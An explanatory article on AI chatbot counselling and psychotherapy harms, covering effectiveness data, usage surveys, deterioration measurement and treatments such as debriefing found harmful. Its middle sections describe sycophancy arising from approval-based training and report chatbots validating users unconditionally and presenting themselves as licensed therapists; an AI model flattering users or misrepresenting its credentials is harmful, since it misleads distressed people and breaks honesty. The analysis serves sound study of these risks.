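# AI counselling at population scale and the known harms of psychotherapy

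## Psychotherapy and AI counselling

Psychotherapy is the treatment of mental health problems through conversation and exercises with a trained person. Since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, many people have taken the same problems to chatbots, some alongside a therapist and some in place of one. AI counselling means any conversation with a chatbot about one's emotional or personal problems, whether or not the product is sold as therapy. A client is anyone who seeks this help, from a person or a chatbot.

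Therapy helps most clients, but some get worse during treatment. Others come to rely on the therapist so much that the rest of their lives suffers, or drift towards the therapist's view of how to live. Clinicians know about these harms from the work of human therapists, who each see perhaps a few dozen clients at a time, whereas one chatbot may talk to millions of people.

### What psychotherapy is and how well it works

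In *Effectiveness of Psychotherapy*, Harrer, Miguel and colleagues (2025) pooled 1,029 randomised trials with 85,952 patients. They define psychotherapy as using psychological methods and a particular way of relating to people to help clients change their behaviour, thoughts or emotions "in directions that the participants deem desirable". Under this definition, the client chooses the direction of change.

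Therapists belong to several schools. Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) teaches clients to notice and change the thoughts and habits that keep a problem going. Psychodynamic therapy, which goes back to Freud, explores feelings and conflicts that the client is only partly aware of. Interpersonal therapy works on the client's current relationships. Supportive therapy, in the tradition of Carl Rogers, offers empathy and acceptance and mostly lets the client lead. The supportive style is the easiest for a chatbot to imitate because it relies heavily on warmth and attentive paraphrase.

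To put different questionnaires on one scale, Harrer and colleagues used a measure called Hedges' g. Leaving aside a small correction for small samples, it is

g = (average symptoms in the control group − average symptoms in the therapy group) ÷ standard deviation,

with both groups measured at the end of treatment. For depression they found g = 0.73. If scores follow a bell curve, the average treated client then ends up less depressed than about 77% of the control group. The effects were largest for phobias (1.25), post-traumatic stress disorder (1.18) and obsessive–compulsive disorder (1.18), and smallest for psychosis (0.32) and suicidal thoughts (0.34). Put another way, therapists must treat three or four people with a phobia for one more to respond than would have done so anyway, and about 15 people with psychosis. CBT has by far the most trials behind it, but the synthesis gave no strong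 sign that it works better than the other schools.

These figures are probably somewhat too high. Many trials compare therapy with a waiting list, which tends to exaggerate the benefit. CBT for depression has an effect size of 0.96 against a waiting list and 0.68 against usual care. For each of the 12 problems studied, only a minority of trials had a low risk of bias. When only those trials are counted, the effect for problem gambling falls from 0.80 to 0.07. The result for depression is much more robust, and the broad conclusion that therapy works holds up under most of the checks.

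Harrer and colleagues excluded unguided self-help programmes, noting that these often work considerably less well than programmes with human support. Their averages therefore describe treatment with some human involvement, and one cannot simply apply them to chatbots. A mean gain of g = 0.73 is also compatible with a minority of clients getting worse, and g does not measure how large that minority is.

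### How a chatbot learns to converse

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers first train the model to predict the next word in a vast body of text, after which it can continue almost any kind of writing, including a sympathetic conversation. They then train it on examples of good replies, so that it answers a question instead of, say, adding similar questions.

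A later stage uses approval. People compare two replies to the same message and pick the one they prefer. From many such choices the developer builds a second model, the reward model, which gives every reply a score r. In the standard version, the developer fits the scores so that

probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

The developer then adjusts the chatbot so that its replies score highly. Some companies also use ratings from ordinary users, and many now use another AI model for some of the judging.

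Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when doing so is inaccurate or against the user's interests. Training a chatbot on human approval can produce it unintentionally. Suppose a client writes that her sister has always been against her and that she is going to cut off contact. The chatbot could warmly support the decision or ask what happened last week. If people prefer the supportive reply 60% of the time, the reward model gives it the higher score, and training repeatedly pushes the chatbot towards replies that score higher. A mild preference in the ratings can therefore become a strong tendency in the chatbot's behaviour. Raters also judge a reply within a minute or so, so their ratings don't measure how the client is doing three months later, which is what a therapist cares about.

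Eck (2026), in *Millions Already Turn to AI for Therapy. Is It Safe?*, describes sycophancy as designed to increase user retention. The mechanism above can produce sycophancy without that intent, though a company that earns money from frequent use has less reason to remove it. In the National Academy of Medicine's *AI Chatbots For Mental Health*, an account of a January 2026 expert panel, the psychologist C. Vaile Wright says that a therapist helps a client understand harmful patterns and find alternatives, whereas a chatbot unconditionally validates what the client already does. "Unconditionally" is probably too strong, because developers also train their models to push back. But other psychologists share her concern. Health Populi (2026), a health-industry blog, reports an April 2026 survey of 1,242 licensed US psychologists, in which 97% believed that chatbots could inadvertently reinforce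 negative behaviours or dysfunctional beliefs. The survey measured professional opinion about what could happen and gives no rate of harm.

Most of this concern is about general-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which nobody built for therapy. A purpose-built chatbot is one that its makers designed and tuned to deliver psychological support. They may train it on therapeutic dialogues, restrict it to one method, or have staff watch for signs of crisis. Sabine Wilhelm, a psychologist at Massachusetts General Hospital, told Eck that the two are "very different things". The psychiatrist John Torous, in the same article, reports that small models tuned for mental health currently have no meaningful advantage in safety or performance over the large general ones. Both could be right. The tuning may add little to the model itself, while the restrictions and the staff around it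 add a good deal. (Trials of both kinds come up later, with the evidence on whether AI counselling makes people worse.)

### Who uses it, and why

Estimates of use run from under 3% to over 50%, largely because the surveys count different things.

Surveys of the general public are the best guide to how common AI counselling is. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February for the Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026*. About half used chatbots at all, and one in ten used them for emotional support. Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* breaks down use for emotional support by age: 20% of those under 30, 13% of those aged 30 to 49, and 2% of those aged 65 and over.

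KFF (2026), a US health policy organisation, polled 1,343 adults at almost the same time and got a higher figure. It found that 16% had used AI for information or advice about their mental health in the past year, which includes looking up symptoms. Only 9% had talked through personal concerns with an AI as they might with a companion, which is close to Pew's one in ten. Nine percent of the roughly 270 million US adults is about 24 million people. An American Psychiatric Association poll in April 2026 found that 28% of US adults had talked with a mental health professional in the past year. AI counselling, narrowly defined, therefore already reaches about a third as many adults as mental health professionals do.

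Surveys that ask broader questions report higher figures. Newsday reports a poll by Elon University and The Washington Post in which 27% of Americans took personal, emotional or social queries to chatbots, but that category also covers entertainment. Open Minds' *More Than Half Of Survey Respondents Use AI To Help Manage Stress* gives the highest figure, 53.6%, from a survey of 507 adults in December 2025. Sampling error in a poll of that size is only four or five points, so the question wording or the recruitment must explain most of the gap, and the Pew and KFF figures look more reliable.

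Use among young people seems to be growing quickly, at least in the United States. The Washington Times (2026) reports a RAND study in which 19.2% of people aged 12 to 21 had sought help from chatbots when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier. Most had told nobody. *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey of more than 24,000 secondary school students in England, of whom only 2.7% used chatbots this way. Nearly all of those students also had help from friends, family or services, though around two-thirds still wanted more support. The American study used a broader question and an older sample, but these differences seem unlikely to explain a sevenfold gap.

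Other surveys measure how many AI users turn to it for mental health support. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports a study in which nearly a third of adult users had done so, as had almost half of users in severe psychological distress. Pew's figures imply about one user in five. People in distress appear to be over-represented among those who seek this support, and a bad counsellor could hurt them most.

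Company figures count accounts, usually without separating them by purpose. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users. We cannot apply the American percentages to that total, because the users live all over the world and the surveys did not ask about weekly use. But if one in a hundred users discussed an emotional problem in a given week, that would be more than nine million people.

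Surveys on why people use AI for health cover all health questions together, so they are only a rough guide to why people use it for counselling. In KFF's poll, 65% of those who used AI for health named quick advice as a major reason, 36% felt more comfortable looking things up privately, and 19% could not afford to see a provider. Among users under 30, 38% had no regular provider or could not get an appointment. In a Gallup survey reported by PBS, about four in ten wanted help outside business hours, and roughly two in ten had felt ignored or dismissed by a provider. KFF also found that 30% of uninsured adults had used AI for mental health advice, compared with 14% of insured adults. For many of these people, the realistic alternative to a chatbot is no counsellor at all, and any fair account of the harms has to consider that.

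Presumably people want privacy from other people and accept some exposure to a company in exchange, even though 77% of the public in the same poll worried about the privacy of medical information given to AI tools.

KFF found that 85% of people who had asked AI about their mental health were at least somewhat satisfied with the answers. Satisfaction is weak evidence of benefit, because users' approval shapes the answers. In *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) found that 36% of US adults overall thought chatbots do more to hurt than to help people who use them for depression, while 17% thought the reverse. The split was 41% to 23% among adults under 30, the age group that makes the most use of chatbots for emotional support.

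### What surrounds a therapist

Human therapists work under arrangements made by their profession, their employers and the law. Most of these arrangements are missing for general-purpose chatbots.

| Arrangement | With a human therapist | With a general-purpose chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | The therapist asks about history, risk and other treatment, and may refer the client elsewhere | The chatbot usually answers the first message as it comes |
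| Contract | Both agree on aims, fees, confidentiality and its limits | The user accepts terms of service |
| Session limits | Typically about an hour a week | Any length, at any hour |
| Supervision | An experienced colleague discusses cases and questions the therapist's judgement | As a rule, no clinician follows the conversation |
| Licence | A board or register checks training and can remove a therapist | No professional licence applies |
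| Complaints route | The client can go to an employer, a professional body or a regulator | The client can usually go only to the company |
| Ending | Both prepare for it and review the work | The user stops writing, or does not |

Some of these gaps have already caused trouble. According to the National Academy of Medicine, chatbots have in some cases presented themselves to users as licensed nurses and therapists. Torous told Eck that companies are not necessarily motivated or equipped to investigate users' complaints. His group runs a public website, MindBench.ai, where people can report faults such as a wrong crisis number. The least noticed item in the table may be the ending, since a chatbot has no last session. In the trials that Harrer and colleagues pooled, treatment for depression averaged about nine sessions, and even treatment for borderline personality disorder, the longest,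 averaged under 50.

The arrangements for overseeing human therapists have gaps. In the United Kingdom, for instance, anyone may use the title "counsellor" or "psychotherapist", and a supervisor mostly hears what the therapist chooses to tell them. But these arrangements do give someone other than the therapist a chance to notice that a client is doing badly.

The question is which known harms of therapy carry over to AI counselling, and which of them grow with the number of clients per counsellor. Scale is a special reason for worry when it changes the share of clients who come to harm, or makes the harm harder to see. If a chatbot harmed the same share of its clients as therapists do, more clients would mean more total harm, but also more benefit in the same proportion. One therapist's bad habit reaches a few dozen people, and other therapists have different habits, whereas a language model's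 bad habit reaches everyone who uses it. A correction to the model also reaches all its users, and no one can correct a whole profession that way.

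## Deterioration: when clients get worse in therapy

Deterioration means that a client's symptoms worsen between the start and end of treatment by more than measurement error would explain. The definition includes worsening from any cause. A client who begins therapy moderately depressed and ends it severely depressed has deteriorated, whether the therapy made her worse, she lost her job halfway through, or her depression was already deepening when she started.

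It is easy to read the word as meaning harm, and researchers have many other words for therapy going wrong. Parry, Crawford and Duggan (2016), in *Iatrogenic harm from psychological therapies*, report that they needed more than 14 search terms to find the research on the subject. ("Iatrogenic" means that the treatment is the cause.)

### Telling unwanted effects apart

In 2013 the German psychiatrist Michael Linden proposed a scheme for sorting these terms. The clinician first notes anything unwanted that has happened since treatment began, whatever its cause. The clinician then asks whether the treatment caused it and, after that, whether the therapist was carrying out the treatment correctly. *Adverse effects of psychotherapy*, the protocol for a systematic review, uses much the same terms.

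| Term | Meaning | Did treatment cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse event (Linden's "unwanted event") | Anything unwanted that happens to the client during treatment | Perhaps |
| Side effect | An unwanted effect of treatment that the therapist carried out correctly | Yes |
| Malpractice reaction | An unwanted effect of treatment that the therapist carried out wrongly | Yes |
| Non-response | No meaningful improvement by the end of treatment | Perhaps |
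| Deterioration | Symptoms clearly worse at the end than at the start | Perhaps |
| Natural course | What the illness would have done without treatment | No |

In practice, deciding whether therapy caused a client's deterioration is often a judgement call. *Evaluating the UE‐ATR Checklist* describes Linden's checklist, which clinicians use to look for 16 kinds of unwanted event. They rate each event from 1 to 5 for how likely it is that the treatment caused it, and from 1 to 5 for severity.

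Exposure therapy shows the difference between a side effect and deterioration. A client with a phobia of dogs spends time near dogs until the fear subsides, and in the early sessions her anxiety goes up. This is a side effect because it is unpleasant and comes from treatment that is being done correctly. *No pain, no gain revisited* (2024), a Dutch study of clients' good and bad experiences in therapy, adds that a treatment with the same benefit and less anxiety would be preferable. The anxiety isn't deterioration, which means being worse at the end of treatment than at the start. Hoppen, Lindemann and Morina (2022), in *Safety of psychological interventions for adult post-traumatic stress disorder*, note that symptoms quite often get worse early in exposure-based treatment and that this does not predict a worse result. The same may not hold for other problems, so therapists can't assume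 that every temporary worsening is part of recovery. The Dutch study also describes a pilot study of 50 inpatients with chronic depression, in which those who reported a temporary worsening were less likely to recover fully.

Family strain is harder to classify. Suppose a client has always given way to her husband, and with her therapist's help she begins to refuse. Her depression lifts, and the couple now argue every weekend. Her questionnaire shows an improvement, so she has not deteriorated. If she finds the arguments unwelcome, they are an adverse event, and since competent treatment led to them, they are also a side effect. But she may think the arguments were overdue. Her husband probably disagrees, and Parry and colleagues point out that treatment can also harm people close to the client. A symptom questionnaire cannot settle whose view should count. (If the therapist wanted her to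 be more assertive and she did not, the trouble is value imposition, a separate harm.)

Clients can also deteriorate and still be satisfied with their therapy. Bloch-Elkouby, Eubanks and colleagues (2019), in *The Difficult Task of Assessing and Interpreting Treatment Deterioration*, describe a 60-year-old man who scored clearly worse after 30 sessions of CBT on one questionnaire about his symptoms and another about his relationships. His therapist had delivered the treatment skilfully, and the two got on well after a difficult start. He was very satisfied with the therapy and blamed his decline on its ending. Older studies found that clients with better outcomes were more satisfied, but some later ones found that clients who had deteriorated were just as likely to be satisfied as those who had improved. Some users of AI counselling could therefore be getting worse even though surveys find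 high satisfaction with it.

### Measuring reliable change

The same person will score slightly differently on a questionnaire from one day to the next, even if her depression has not changed. Jacobson and Truax (1991), in *Clinical Significance*, set out the test that most researchers now use to decide whether a change is too large to put down to this imprecision. It has two steps:

S = SD × √2 × √(1 − r)

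RC = (score after treatment − score before treatment) ÷ S

SD is the standard deviation of the clients' scores before treatment. The reliability r runs from 0 to 1 and measures how consistent the questionnaire is. The factor √2 accounts for the error in both scores. S is the typical size of the difference between two scores from a person who has not changed, and RC is the client's change in score divided by S. If RC is above 1.96 or below −1.96, the change is reliable.

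The PHQ-9, a common depression questionnaire, has nine questions that each score from 0 to 3, so totals run from 0 to 27 and higher is worse. In *Potential Harms of Feedback After Web-Based Depression Screening*, a trial of online screening, the standard deviation was 4 and the researchers took the reliability to be 0.84. The square root of 1 − 0.84 is 0.4, so

S = 4 × 1.41 × 0.4 = 2.26,

and the threshold is 1.96 × 2.26 = 4.4 points. Scores are whole numbers, so a client has to rise by five. One who goes from 12 to 17 has an RC of 2.2 and has deteriorated. One who goes from 12 to 16 has an RC of 1.8 and counts as unchanged.

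The threshold depends on the numbers used to calculate it. For a more varied group of clients, with a standard deviation of 6, the same formula gives 6.7 points. England's National Health Service (NHS) uses a fixed threshold of 6 points, according to *The Effectiveness of Mindfulness-Based Cognitive Therapy (MBCT) in Real-World Healthcare Services*. Researchers also choose which reliability figure to use. *Reliable and Clinically Significant Change (RCSC)*, a methods guide, describes one kind that measures how well the questions agree with each other on a single occasion and another that compares scores from two occasions. The first is almost always higher, which lowers the threshold and makes more clients count as changed. Some of the trials that Hoppen and colleagues reviewed skipped the formula and counted even a one-point rise as deterioration. Deterioration rates from two studies can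 therefore be compared only if the studies used comparable thresholds.

Even a correct threshold produces false alarms. If measurement error follows a bell curve, 5% of people who have not changed will land beyond ±1.96. Among 1,000 such clients, researchers would label about 25 as worse and 25 as better. The 2.5% wrongly labelled as worse is large compared with the deterioration rates in published trials, which are often around 4%.

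We can't simply subtract 2.5 from 4, however, because the false alarms come mainly from people who have changed little. A client whose depression has really eased by four points would need an error of more than eight points to look worse, which almost never happens. An untreated group usually has more people who have changed little, so the false alarms probably make therapy look slightly more protective against deterioration than it is. The test also misses some people who do get worse. With the figures from the screening trial, a client who has really become three points worse has only about a one in four chance of crossing the threshold.

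### How many clients get worse

In 1966, the psychologist Allen Bergin made one of the first systematic attempts to find out whether therapy makes some clients worse. He re-examined seven studies in which therapy had seemed to make no difference because treated and untreated groups had changed by similar amounts on average. *No pain, no gain revisited* reports that he found more spread in the treated clients' results, with more of them improving a lot and more becoming a lot worse than in the untreated groups. If therapy makes one client ten points better and another ten points worse, the average change is zero, and a researcher who looks only at averages will conclude that therapy does nothing. Bergin interpreted the wider spread as a sign that therapy can substantially help or harm clients. Seven studies from before 1966 are weak evidence about therapy today, and a few unusual clients can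 widen the spread in a small group, but his review gave later researchers a reason to look beyond the average.

Another psychologist, Michael Lambert, made the widely quoted estimate that 5 to 10% of adult clients in clinical trials end treatment worse than they began. Other research suggests 7 to 15% for clients with substance use disorders. Bloch-Elkouby and colleagues give Lambert's figure as a share of the 35 to 40% of clients who do not improve, which would make it only about 2 to 4% of all clients. The other papers that cite him apply it to all clients, which seems the more likely reading.

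Figures from ordinary services look similar. *Exploring the Prevalence and Predictors of Deterioration* (Perez Morales, 2024), a doctoral thesis at the University of Sheffield, cites NHS data in which about 6% of clients deteriorated after low-intensity CBT. Low-intensity CBT is short and highly structured, often based on workbooks or an online course, with limited support from a trained worker.

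These percentages aren't rates of harm, because they don't account for what would have happened without therapy. Estimating that requires trials with a control group. *Negative effects of psychotherapies for adult depression* (Cuijpers et al., 2018) found 18 randomised trials that reported deterioration, with 23 comparisons between a therapy and a control condition. Clients in therapy had 0.39 times the controls' risk of deteriorating, a reduction of 61%. The 95% confidence interval was 0.27 to 0.57, so even the upper bound implies a reduction of over 40%. Therapy prevented one case of deterioration for every 20 people treated. The median deterioration rate in the therapy groups was 4%, but some trials had rates over 10%.

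The results for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) look even better. Hoppen and colleagues pooled 56 trials with 4,230 clients. Where the control group received nothing or went on a waiting list, less than 1% of the therapy clients deteriorated, against about 11% of the controls. When the controls received some other attention, such as usual care, the figures were about 0.4% and 4%. But in trials that compared one therapy with another, between 4 and 5% of clients deteriorated in both groups. It is unclear why similar treatments produced so much more deterioration in these trials. One of the trials checked clients at every session and so caught temporary dips, but removing it made little difference. Hoppen and colleagues also found preliminary signs of more harm in group treatment and internet treatment than in individual face-to-face therapy, though few trials of either kind had reported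 harms.

*Patient experience of negative effects of psychological treatment* (Crawford, Thana and colleagues, 2016) analyses a survey of people in treatment for anxiety or depression at 184 services in England and Wales. Of 14,587 respondents, 763 (5.2%) agreed that they had experienced "lasting bad effects from the treatment", and another 7.7% were unsure. The researchers chose the word "lasting" after interviews in which clients had distinguished upsetting moments in therapy from longer-term damage.

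The rate varied a good deal between groups:

- About 5% of white clients reported lasting bad effects, compared with 12% of Asian clients and 10% of Black clients. After adjustment for other factors, the odds were about 2.1 times as high for Asian clients as for white clients, and 2.5 times as high for Black clients.
- The "bisexual/other" group had about twice the odds of heterosexual clients.
- Clients aged 75 and over had about a quarter of the odds of those aged 18 to 24.

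Some of these groups were small. Only 159 respondents were Black, and 16 of them reported bad effects, so the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 4.4. Psychodynamic therapy had a higher raw rate than CBT (9% against 4%), but the difference was no longer clear after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

Clients who felt they had received enough information before therapy began also had 35% lower odds of reporting lasting bad effects, and those who weren't sure what kind of therapy they had received had 51% higher odds. Preparation may protect clients by giving them realistic expectations, or those who had a bad time may have decided afterwards that nobody had warned them. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations, but clients have a right to know the risks either way, and telling them takes little effort.

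Only 19% of the people who received the questionnaire sent back a usable answer. This could bias the 5.2% in either direction, since unhappy clients may have been more eager to reply or may have wanted nothing more to do with the service. *Patient experience of lasting negative effects of psychological interventions* (McQuaid, Sanatinia and colleagues, 2021) later reported answers to a similar question from people who had finished treatment in specialist NHS services, which see more severe and complicated cases. Lasting bad effects were reported by 90 of 662 respondents, or 14.1%, but the response rate was even lower, at 14.8%. Clients who had not discussed their progress with the therapist had about twice the odds of giving a neutral or bad answer, though again the bad experience may have affected what they remembered.

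Crawford's 5% and Lambert's 5 to 10% measure different things, so neither confirms the other. A survey like Crawford's picks up harms that no symptom score would show, but it relies on clients to judge what caused them. In the Dutch study, 69% of clients reported at least one negative experience by the middle of treatment, but of the 80 with complete data, only one had reliably deteriorated by the end. Negative experiences did not predict the final symptom score once the researchers adjusted for how ill clients had been at the start, though a sample of 80 could easily miss a modest link.

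*Negative experiences in psychotherapy from clients' perspective* (2023) synthesised 51 interview-based and similar studies. In more than half of the studies, clients described therapists who devalued them, for instance by dismissing their problems or showing disrespect. In over a third, clients felt that their therapist had not understood them. Clients can still have a good outcome after such experiences, but some leave therapy because of them before anyone measures their outcome.

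### How therapy can protect people on average and still harm some

Suppose researchers could follow 1,000 depressed people through therapy and 1,000 similar people without it. The results of Cuijpers and colleagues give a rough idea of the totals. If therapy multiplies the risk by 0.39 and prevents one case for every 20 people treated, then about 82 of the 1,000 untreated people would deteriorate, and about 32 of the treated ones. (This is a back-calculation. The trials defined deterioration in too many ways for the researchers to pool the rates themselves, and "untreated" here includes people in all the control conditions.)

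The difference of 50 is a net figure. It equals the number of people whom therapy saves from deteriorating minus the number whom it causes to deteriorate, and many combinations give the same answer:

| | 1,000 untreated | 1,000 treated, if therapy makes nobody deteriorate | 1,000 treated, if therapy makes 20 people deteriorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would deteriorate without therapy | 82 | 82 | 82 |
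| Of these, therapy saves | 0 | 50 | 70 |
| Deteriorate despite therapy | 0 | 32 | 12 |
| Deteriorate because of therapy | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Total who deteriorate | 82 | 32 | 32 |

A trial shows only the bottom row of the table, which is the same in both treated columns. In the last column, therapy is still an excellent choice for a new client who knows nothing else about herself, but it has also made 20 people worse who would have been all right without it.

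Therapy cannot have caused more deterioration than there was, so the totals do set a limit. In this example, therapy made at most 32 people in 1,000 worse. For PTSD, in the trials with untreated controls, the limit is about eight. These limits apply to the average across the therapies and clients in the trials. A particular therapist can do much worse, and so can a particular method, as some once-standard treatments did.

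Nobody can observe the same client both with and without therapy, and the outcome that did not happen is called the counterfactual. The psychologists Sona Dimidjian and Steven Hollon, whose argument Bloch-Elkouby and colleagues summarise, point out that before-and-after scores can therefore mislead in both directions. A client whose depression would have worsened by ten points without therapy might worsen by only five with it, so she has deteriorated even though therapy helped her. A grieving client who would have improved by ten points on his own might improve by only four with a therapist who keeps him going over the loss. The results show him as improved, although therapy has set him back by six points. The ceiling of 32 excludes cases like his because they do not count as deterioration.

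### Why trials rarely show whom therapy harmed

Most trials are too small even to measure the net effect on deterioration. Trials in the large synthesis from the previous section averaged about 84 clients. At the rates in the table above, a trial with 42 clients in each group would have, on average, between one and two deteriorate in therapy and between three and four without it, a difference that chance could easily reverse. A single trial would need roughly 330 clients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which is why Parry and colleagues want every trial's deterioration rates published so that others can pool them.

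Dropout makes deterioration harder to detect. Someone who feels that therapy is hurting her may well stop coming and never fill in the last questionnaire. If the researchers analyse only the clients who finished, their results will not include her.

A much larger trial would give a more precise net figure but would not show which clients therapy had harmed. Finding that out requires investigating individual cases, which researchers have seldom done. None of the PTSD trials that compared therapy with a control condition reported why clients had deteriorated. The one trial of group therapies that did look into causes attributed 73% of the cases of deterioration in trauma-focused CBT to the treatment, and 33% of those in a therapy that concentrated on present-day problems. This was the trial that measured symptoms at every session, and the worsening it attributed to treatment appeared to be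 temporary. Such attributions depend on the judgement of the people making them, and therapists are poor at noticing when their clients decline.

Perez Morales applied a statistical model to the records of NHS clients who had received low-intensity CBT. She estimated that about 16% had deteriorated, 11% because of the treatment and 5% because of the course of their illness. If that were right, treatment alone would be causing more deterioration than the official NHS figures record from all causes. But everyone in the data had received the treatment, so the split depends on the model's assumptions, and the trials with control groups point to much lower numbers. Her description of the people who did badly is more useful. They tended to have several mental health problems at once, be severely impaired in daily life, be out of work, and live in deprived areas.

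This evidence comes from the minority of trials that report harms. Only 6% of the depression trials that compared therapy with a control condition gave deterioration rates, and 36% of the eligible PTSD trials reported any harms. The review in Perez Morales's thesis found 44 studies of low-intensity CBT, seven of which gave deterioration rates, ranging from 0 to 6%. Trials that don't report deterioration may have had more of it, or the researchers may not have thought to calculate it. Nobody knows which, so the reassuring averages should be treated with some caution.

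Drug trials report harms much more often, partly because they are required to monitor side effects. *No pain, no gain revisited* cites a comparison of 45 trials in which papers on drug treatment were 9 to 20 times more likely to report adverse events than papers on psychotherapy. Another review found that only 28 of 132 trials of psychological treatments gave any sign that the researchers had monitored adverse events. Parry and colleagues describe trial plans in which the researchers said they would not record adverse events. In one plan, the researchers justified this by saying there was no evidence that CBT was harmful, but trials that don't record harms can't provide such evidence.

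Trials have become better at tracking harm since then. A 2023 review found that 60% of published psychotherapy trials that had registered their plans in advance reported on harmful events, although the trials still defined and measured these events differently. *Efficacy, moderators and mediators of cognitive behavioural analysis system of psychotherapy (CBASP)*, the plan for a current trial with severely depressed inpatients, is a good example of this improvement. The researchers will ask about side effects at weeks 5, 10, 16 and 64 and record adverse events throughout, including new symptoms, suicidal thoughts and problems between client and therapist. The therapists first judge whether treatment was to blame, and the lead investigators and a safety board check their judgement.

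## Standard treatments that turned out to do harm

Most of the trials discussed so far found that therapy helped the average client, so any harm fell on a minority. But some treatments may leave people worse off on average, even when well-trained therapists deliver them correctly. When this happens, the method itself is at fault, so better supervision will not remove the problem. Everyone who receives the treatment is at risk, though many may not be harmed.

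### Lilienfeld's list

In *Psychological Treatments That Cause Harm* (2007), the American psychologist Scott Lilienfeld proposed a list of potentially harmful treatments. A treatment qualified if it had caused lasting psychological or physical harm to clients or people close to them, and if independent research teams had found the same harm. The requirement that harm be lasting excludes the temporary rise in anxiety during exposure therapy. Lilienfeld gave most weight to randomised trials, but he also accepted reports of sudden, rare events soon after treatment began, because these can be linked to the treatment without a control group. One example is the death of a child during "rebirthing", a supposed treatment for attachment problems.

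The list included debriefing after trauma, recovered-memory techniques, grief counselling for people with a normal reaction to bereavement, and Scared Straight programmes, in which prisoners try to frighten teenagers out of crime. A treatment could be listed even if it helped some people.

Williams, Botanov and colleagues (2021), in *Potentially harmful therapies*, re-examined more than 70 reports on the listed treatments. They checked whether researchers reported their statistics correctly, whether the trials were large enough, and whether significant results were suspiciously common for trials of that size. They also calculated whether the data favoured harm over no effect or benefit. Most of the results were ambiguous. In Scientific American's *Some Psychological Interventions Are More Harmful Than Helpful*, the team names debriefing and Scared Straight as the two treatments that looked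 more likely to harm than to help.

Grief counselling, by contrast, seemed to help. Much of the case against it rested on a claim that 38% of clients got worse, but in 2007 Dale Larson and William Hoyt traced that number to an unpublished dissertation and found no sound basis for it. Claims of harm can be as badly supported as claims of benefit, and the evidence of harm in the four cases below varies a good deal in quality.

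### Debriefing after trauma

In the 1980s Jeffrey Mitchell, a psychologist and former firefighter, developed debriefing to help emergency crews after a distressing incident. Within a few days, trained leaders took the group through what had happened and what they had thought and felt, and explained that their reactions were normal. Debriefing was meant to prevent PTSD. Others soon used it with individual victims of burns, crime and road accidents. Some employers, including banks in Britain and Australia, made it compulsory, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

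Mayou, Hobbs and colleagues (2003), in *Psychological Debriefing for Road Traffic Accident Victims*, tested debriefing on 106 people admitted to an Oxford hospital. They randomly offered each patient either an hour of debriefing, usually within two days of the accident, or nothing. Three years later they reassessed 61 of them. The debriefed patients had more pain, more general psychiatric symptoms and more trouble with everyday life than the controls. Six debriefed patients (20%) and one control (3%) had major chronic health problems.

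The debriefed and control groups showed no clear overall difference in intrusive memories and avoidance, the symptoms that debriefing most directly targets. But among patients who had scored high on these soon after the accident, those who were debriefed still had symptoms three years later, while those in the control group had recovered. This is alarming, since these patients most needed help. But the result rests on about 17 patients, eight of them debriefed, and the debriefed ones had worse injuries. When the researchers adjusted for injuries, the difference became borderline.

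The Cochrane Collaboration published and later updated the standard review of the evidence, *Psychological debriefing for preventing post traumatic stress disorder (PTSD)* (Rose, Bisson and colleagues, 2002). It covers 15 trials of single-session debriefing and found no evidence that debriefing prevents PTSD. In a trial with burns patients, the odds of PTSD after 13 months were 2.5 times as high in the debriefed group as in the control group (confidence interval 1.2 to 5.1). However, the debriefed patients had been more badly injured, and more patients had dropped out of one group than the other. The reviewers say that adjusting for initial distress made no difference, but critics cited in *Revisiting the debriefing debate* (Stileman and Jones, 2023) say that adjusting for the severity of the injuries removed the effect.

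A single debriefing session may do harm by stirring up the memory and ending too soon, whereas exposure therapy continues until the fear subsides. Debriefing may also interfere with people who were coping well by not thinking about the event, or encourage them to brood on it. Rose and colleagues suggest that it could cause distress by telling people what distress to expect. These are all guesses, and none of the trials shows which is right.

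Defenders of debriefing object that Mitchell designed it for teams of professionals, in sessions of one to three hours, not for injured strangers in hospital. Stileman and Jones therefore looked at debriefing after traumatic events at work. In 17 studies with a control group, debriefed people had slightly fewer symptoms, by 0.11 standard deviations, but the interval ran from 0.28 fewer to 0.07 more. In the five randomised trials, the difference was 0.05. These results don't support Williams and colleagues' conclusion that group debriefing is probably harmful, but they also give little reason to offer it.

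The lack of benefit from debriefing is well established, while the harm to individual accident victims is plausible but depends on two small trials with unlucky randomisation. On this evidence, Rose and colleagues called for an end to compulsory debriefing. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises against offering it at all. Both seem right, because strong evidence of harm isn't needed to stop requiring a treatment with no demonstrated benefit.

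### The Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study

In the 1930s the physician Richard Cabot set out to keep boys in two working-class Massachusetts cities out of crime by giving them a reliable adult friend. Staff matched boys in pairs on 142 characteristics and tossed a coin to decide which boy in each pair got a counsellor. The other boy got no special services. Wartime shortages cut the project from 325 pairs to 253. The counsellors visited about twice a month for an average of five and a half years. They took the boys on trips, tutored them and advised their families.

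*Cohort Profile* (Welsh, Zane and colleagues, 2022) reports that by 1948, 96 of the boys with counsellors had appeared in court, compared with 92 of the others. By 1956, 107 of the boys with counsellors had been convicted of a serious crime, compared with 95 of the others. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the project appeared merely to have failed.

The criminologist Joan McCord traced the men in middle age and published the results in *A thirty-year follow-up of treatment effects* (1978) and later papers. Among the men with a criminal conviction, those from the treatment group were more likely to have another. Treated men were also more likely to have symptoms of alcoholism, signs of mental illness, high blood pressure or heart trouble, and less prestigious jobs. More of them had died before 35.

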